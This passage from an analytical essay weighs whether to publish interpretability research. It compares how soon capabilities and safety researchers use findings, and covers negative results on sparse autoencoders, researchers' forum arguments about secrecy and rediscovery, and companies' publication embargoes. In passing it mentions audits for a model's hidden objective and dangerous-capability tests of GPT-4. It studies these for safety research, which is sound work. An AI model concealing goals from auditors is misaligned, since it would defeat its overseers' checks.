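| Induction heads | March 2022 | Jamba, through H3 and Mamba, March 2024 | 2 years |
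| Attention sinks | September 2023 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | 23 months |
| Steering with an added vector | May 2023 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 28 months |
| Sparse autoencoders find readable features | September 2023 | The same audit | 2 years |
| Linear probes | October 2016 | Gemini, by January 2026 | Just over 9 years |

H3 was a research project, so its ten months should be compared with the time safety research took. The March 2025 exercise in which teams used sparse autoencoders to look for a hidden objective, for example, came 18 months after the method. For models that companies released, capabilities and safety researchers both usually took about two years. H3's ten months therefore doesn't show that capabilities researchers act on findings much sooner than safety researchers do. These six rows can't establish an average, because they leave out every finding that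 nobody used.

Nobody seems to have estimated how much later any of these uses would have come if the original team had withheld its finding. The times in the table don't show this, because the gap between a finding and its use might have been just as long if the finding had appeared a year later. The three weeks between the two sparse autoencoder papers had the same limitation.

### When a finding proves less useful than expected

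In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and hoped that the autoencoder's readable features would help with prompts unlike those in the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations did better than one that used the autoencoder's features. The team decided to lower the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

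Others were reaching similar conclusions. In January 2025, a Stanford group that included Potts reported in *AxBench* that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at both steering models and detecting concepts. A February paper that shared some authors with DeepMind's post found that sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in probes. By 2025 so many people were using sparse autoencoders that several teams had reason to check whether the method helped.

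These results are consistent with the successful audits. To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples of what they want to detect. An auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what it is, but can use a sparse autoencoder to get a list of candidates. DeepMind's team thought the method could still be useful for this kind of exploration.

They do reduce the benefit one should assign to publishing the method in 2023. A safety team that expected it to provide the best detector of harmful requests would have overestimated the value of each month gained, because the older, simpler probe was already public. No one could have known this at the time. Finding out where the method helped took about 18 months of work by many teams, most of which had the method only because it was published.

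## What researchers have said about publishing and replaceability

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, by Hobbhahn and Chan, includes statements from other researchers, and a long discussion followed in the comments. These opinions are weaker evidence than counts or historical cases, because no one quoted gave a measurement of how soon other teams would repeat a finding, and several were predicting the effects of tools that did not yet exist. Their reasons can still be examined, and very few of them concerned rediscovery.

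### Arguments for publishing

A researcher who signed only as Richard thought it "straightforwardly good" to publish almost all interpretability work. He ranked the danger of publishing far below other problems, such as how the effective altruism movement deals with AI companies. He also suspected that objectors were following a moral rule more than estimating consequences. The best case for his view is that a small community has limited attention, and worrying about every paper leaves less of it for larger decisions. But he did not say how small he thought the effects were, so a reader who disagrees with his ranking has little to check.

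A commenter supplied part of the missing argument. Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so the same amount of help makes a much larger difference to interpretability. For example, a finding worth ten researchers' work to each field would add 10% to an interpretability field of 100 people and 0.1% to a capabilities field of 10,000. The commenter also thought that researchers seldom improve training by accident, because so many people are already trying to improve it on purpose. The argument about field size is weak because it assumes that a finding helps both fields equally, whereas a more efficient architecture is worth more to a larger field because everyone there can use it.

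Neel Nanda considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard because he wanted interpretability to become a large field that included academics, some of whom would be excited about capabilities. He worried about results that directly help capabilities researchers, as induction heads had, but thought that trying to trace indirect effects would paralyse people. He thought newcomers in particular worried far too much, since an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to advance capabilities. He also thought that a better understanding of superposition would be well worth its side effects on capabilities, though Hobbhahn and Chan had urged caution about such foundational insights.

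Nanda thought the question worth asking was whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to the understanding of models. A team can answer this by looking at its own result, which is much easier than guessing what other teams will do. The induction heads paper would probably have passed this test because it added a great deal of understanding, even though Nanda gave it as an example of a direct effect on capabilities.

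The LessWrong user 1a3orn defended openness in a reply to Nate Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). 1a3orn argued that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy if they expect one big insight to solve interpretability. A small group could perhaps work towards such an insight in private, but interpretability also needs software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and change it, as they did with PyTorch, a library for building neural networks.

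1a3orn then compared two possible worlds five years in the future. In one, capabilities have arrived six months sooner, but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily and does so. In the other, capabilities arrive six months later and the tools to do this don't exist. 1a3orn preferred the first.

Preferring to have all the interpretability tools rather than none is reasonable if people use them to find dangerous behaviour, but not if they mostly use them to make better products. 1a3orn expected people to look inside their models to improve them, which could mean either. A team deciding whether to publish a single method rarely faces a choice between all the tools and none, because other teams will go on releasing theirs.

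Another commenter suggested that interpretability might settle disagreements about how hard alignment is, even if it does nothing to make alignment easier. If alignment turns out to be hard, this evidence could help governments act, but only if they and their critics can see it. Sharing findings privately would mostly lose this benefit.

### Arguments for keeping findings private

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered interpretability some of the best research that many people could pursue in small steps, but he wanted researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. He proposed a network across several organisations whose members would share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

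He did not think most of the field had reached that point. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he guessed that it was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would find serious capability improvements before it could prevent a disaster, so it would have to go private first. His advice and Nanda's may therefore have differed very little for an ordinary paper in 2023. They disagreed more about what to do once the tools became good.

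Soares wanted the network to be large and thriving, but secrets are harder to keep in a large network. If each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking an important finding, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% with ten members and 63% with 100. The network could restrict its most sensitive findings to a few people, but it would then lose some of the free exchange that was supposed to make up for not publishing.

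Lucius, who gave only his first name, thought that interpretability had not improved capabilities much because it was still very bad. He thought proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it. He said anyone who understood models that well would probably see how to improve them greatly, because developers had found the current designs mostly by guesswork.

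A commenter with a similar standard argued that understanding a network helps people align it and improve it about equally, just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. Some insights might favour one side, but researchers would probably learn which ones only years after publishing them. If that is right, teams can't follow Hobbhahn and Chan's recommendation to sort findings by their likely effects.

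The rule of equal proportion has some exceptions. Stephen Casper, who accused the field of reinventing older ideas, noted that many methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a sparse coding scheme for superposition was less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers. Sparse autoencoders, which are a scheme of that kind, followed a few months later. So it seems possible to roughly sort at least some tools in advance by how likely they are to advance capabilities.

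The past record may also be a poor guide to the future. One person who replied to Soares had doubted that interpretability would help capabilities, because most advances seemed to come from trial and error. But as models become more expensive, each trial costs more, and researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas. If so, a finding that nobody used in 2023 could have attracted much more interest later.

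James Payor thought Anthropic's work on transformer circuits was great and was glad to have read it, but he expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". He thought publicity would mostly help capabilities, because more people and money go into capabilities than into understanding models, and progress on capabilities seems easier. He gave Hyena as an example. Another participant replied that the same publicity could draw many researchers into useful interpretability work. Payor preferred to recruit them through invitation-only workshops.

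He also acknowledged that not much had happened yet in either direction. His example looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because a hybrid model without H3's new layer did almost as well as one with it. The general worry doesn't depend on that example, but he offered little other evidence for it.

Payor and Lucius both saw that researchers had no good way to share findings privately across organisations. Lucius suggested confidentiality agreements, some based only on honour, and wanted the field to set them up early to avoid losing time later. Payor imagined a version of arXiv where authors approve each reader, but he couldn't picture it working. In the meantime, by private sharing he mostly meant keeping findings within a single research group.

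NicholasKross (2023), in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, considered the extreme case of a sealed laboratory that never releases its results. Such a laboratory cannot help the companies that train the most powerful models to make them safer. If it shares results only with those companies, they will probably also use the results to improve capabilities. This is a serious problem for Soares's network, because the people with the most use for a safety method often work for the companies he would not want to help.

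### Choosing different research

Casper advised that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it at all. Even secret work can be misused or copied. He thought people who do take on risky projects should have no financial stake in the results. He also thought it especially important to publish methods that make models more interpretable but somewhat reduce their performance. His examples, which included adversarial training and methods that separate a network into modules, suggest this is because companies have less reason to develop such methods themselves.

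Nanda agreed that choosing the right project matters more than deciding whether to publish it, but added that the harm can be hard to foresee. A team that chooses not to look for a more efficient architecture may still notice one while studying something else.

Rediscovery gives Casper's advice some extra support. If several other teams are about to make a finding, one more team adds little by working on it, whether the finding is dangerous or not. A safety team that believes others will soon solve its problem has a reason to choose a different one. It should consider this at the start of the project, before it has spent months on the work.

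### Who relies on rediscovery

None of the researchers above argued that publishing is acceptable because somebody else will make the same finding. If somebody else would, their views would change in different ways:

| View | If other teams would soon publish the same finding |
|---|---|
| Publish almost everything (Richard, Nanda) | Each paper does less harm but also adds less to the field |
| Accept capabilities six months sooner in return for good tools (1a3orn) | One team's decision has little effect on either the six months or the tools |
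| Share within a closed network (Soares) | The network keeps the finding from outsiders only briefly |
| Publishing the transformer circuits work was harmful (Payor) | The harm was smaller, because similar work would have appeared anyway |
| Avoid work that is too risky to publish (Casper) | Avoiding it hardly delays the finding, but the team can do something else |

The clearest examples of reliance on rediscovery come from forum commenters. One, replying to Huben's *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, claimed that "no one team is critical" to sparse autoencoder research. Even if that were right, it would not mean that teams should publish. Soares could accept the claim and use it to argue for a rule covering the whole field.

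The other example concerned ARC Evals, a group that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release and later became METR. Its tests may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 carry out a series of tasks without a person directing each step. AutoGPT's developers had read about the tests in OpenAI's published account of the model. A commenter thought the tests had probably made no more than a few weeks' difference, because many people, including the makers of LangChain, were already building similar programs.

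This argument is better than the one about sparse autoencoders because it rests on a competitor that was already at work. The commenter also said that the benefits of the evaluations seemed strong, which is a reason to accept a small acceleration. But nobody had checked how close the other developers were, and the case concerns a way of using models that many programmers could try at home. A finding about a model's internal workings might take much longer to repeat.

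In a related argument about people rather than findings, an academic at the University of Melbourne said that their colleagues were going to publish something, so it was better for them to publish interpretability work than capabilities work. This supports open recruitment if the new recruits would otherwise have improved models, but it does not show that any particular finding is safe to publish. The academic also expected these recruits to prefer work useful for both interpretability and capabilities.

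### From "others will find it" to "publish it"

If others will soon rediscover a finding, little is also lost by keeping it secret. Another alignment researcher used this reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, and would not publish an idea so important that people will necessarily discover it while building advanced AI. Someone else will eventually publish it, and the researcher can then discuss it openly. Until then, the researcher can keep working on it in private.

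One reply is that the decision can then depend on benefits such as credit and recruitment, which hardly change with the length of the wait. Another is that the researcher may wait much longer than expected, since waiting for others works best in a field where most people still publish. A company that discovers the idea might use it without publishing, which would make it available to capabilities researchers there but not to safety researchers elsewhere.

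A team that wants credit for a result also has a motive to believe that others would rediscover it. The team can then tell itself that the harm would have happened anyway and avoid examining it. Scientists already tend to overestimate the competition, as Hill and Stein's structural biologists did. The commenter on ARC Evals saw the danger of wishful thinking and the need to guard against it when weighing such plans.

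Fear can bias the estimate in the other direction. Another forum writer argued that people who are afraid of making AI more dangerous take vague harms seriously but dismiss equally vague benefits. The anxious newcomers Nanda described may be an example. A team could guard against both errors by asking someone who gains nothing from the paper to estimate how long rediscovery would take, and by requiring the names of actual competitors. The team could also ask whether it would accept the same estimate as a reason to withhold the paper.

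The inference fails most clearly when many teams make it, because together they could delay a finding far longer than any of them could alone. A team that cannot influence the others may still be right to publish. But interpretability researchers can talk to one another and agree on norms, so they should not treat other teams' behaviour as fixed.

### A few weeks or ten per cent

In the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one commenter estimated that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. That might raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The commenter gave no calculation for the 10%, so it is a guess, like the estimate for ARC Evals.

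The guesses of a few weeks and 10% are compatible because the first is for the effect of one group's work and the second is for the effect of a norm on everybody's. Over five years, 10% faster progress would bring capabilities forward by six months, the same amount that 1a3orn was willing to accept. Nine findings that each saved three weeks would have the same effect if their savings added up.

The effects of withholding individual findings might overlap, which would make the total smaller than the sum of the separate estimates. But an estimate of three weeks for one finding assumes that other teams keep publishing, so a norm that stopped them too could have an effect larger than that sum.

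The commenter's opponent said that almost nobody has a substantial effect on capabilities, but agreed that publishing norms could, and thought those norms could also substantially affect interpretability. The two disagreed about whether the proposed caution would slow capabilities rather than interpretability. 1a3orn's preference similarly shows that someone can expect six months' acceleration and still think it worth accepting.

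### Company practice since 2023

Companies have been withholding more research for commercial reasons. Drawing on a 2023 *Washington Post* report, Fox Business reported in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* that Google had decided to publish AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in the same period that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because sufficiently powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that by February 2024 leading companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

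On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported new restrictions on publishing research at Google DeepMind. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the embargo lasted up to six months and that the company blocked other papers entirely. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says some of the withheld work reportedly made Google's models look weak or exposed faults in OpenAI's.

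These accounts all repeat one newspaper report, so their agreement does not make its claims more certain. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Those interviews are fairly good evidence that the restrictions existed, but it is less clear how many papers the restrictions affected, or whether any of those papers were about interpretability.

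A six-month embargo can delay readers by less than six months, because another team may publish the same finding first. If other teams would publish it at a rate of 1.6 a year, as in the earlier example, there is a 55% chance that one of them does so before the embargo ends, and the average delay is about four months. At a rate of 3% a year, readers would almost always wait the full six months.

A company would gain little from an embargo if it expected competitors to find everything within weeks. DeepMind's embargo policy is therefore some evidence that its managers, who were in a good position to judge, thought secrecy could preserve a lead for months. The evidence is weak because a company may also delay a paper to protect its reputation, and managers may overestimate how far ahead they are.

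DeepMind's interpretability researchers have continued to publish since that report, for example on their probes for Gemini. The large companies' interpretability teams have said little in public about how they decide what to withhold, and outsiders can't judge a policy from published papers alone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a general form of replaceability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he describes AI progress as too powerful to stop, but thinks people can change the order in which they build things. If so, publishing a safety method sooner can still matter. He also did not treat the overall speed as completely fixed. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, by September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow down, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind supported the call.

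Companies also influence what outsiders can publish about their models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators. But as recently as 5 October, they were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said the information companies want to protect can overlap with what the public needs to judge a model's risks.

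Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text. If such limits remain, an outside team could be unable to publish an important finding about a model, no matter how long another team would take to rediscover it.

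Contracts can also limit what employees say about these policies. In autumn 2026, some DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a clause forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. In November, IBTimes UK reported that Google had removed the lifelong restriction for new employees but had not changed existing contracts. If a company's researchers rarely complain in public, that is therefore weak evidence that they agree with its decisions about publishing.
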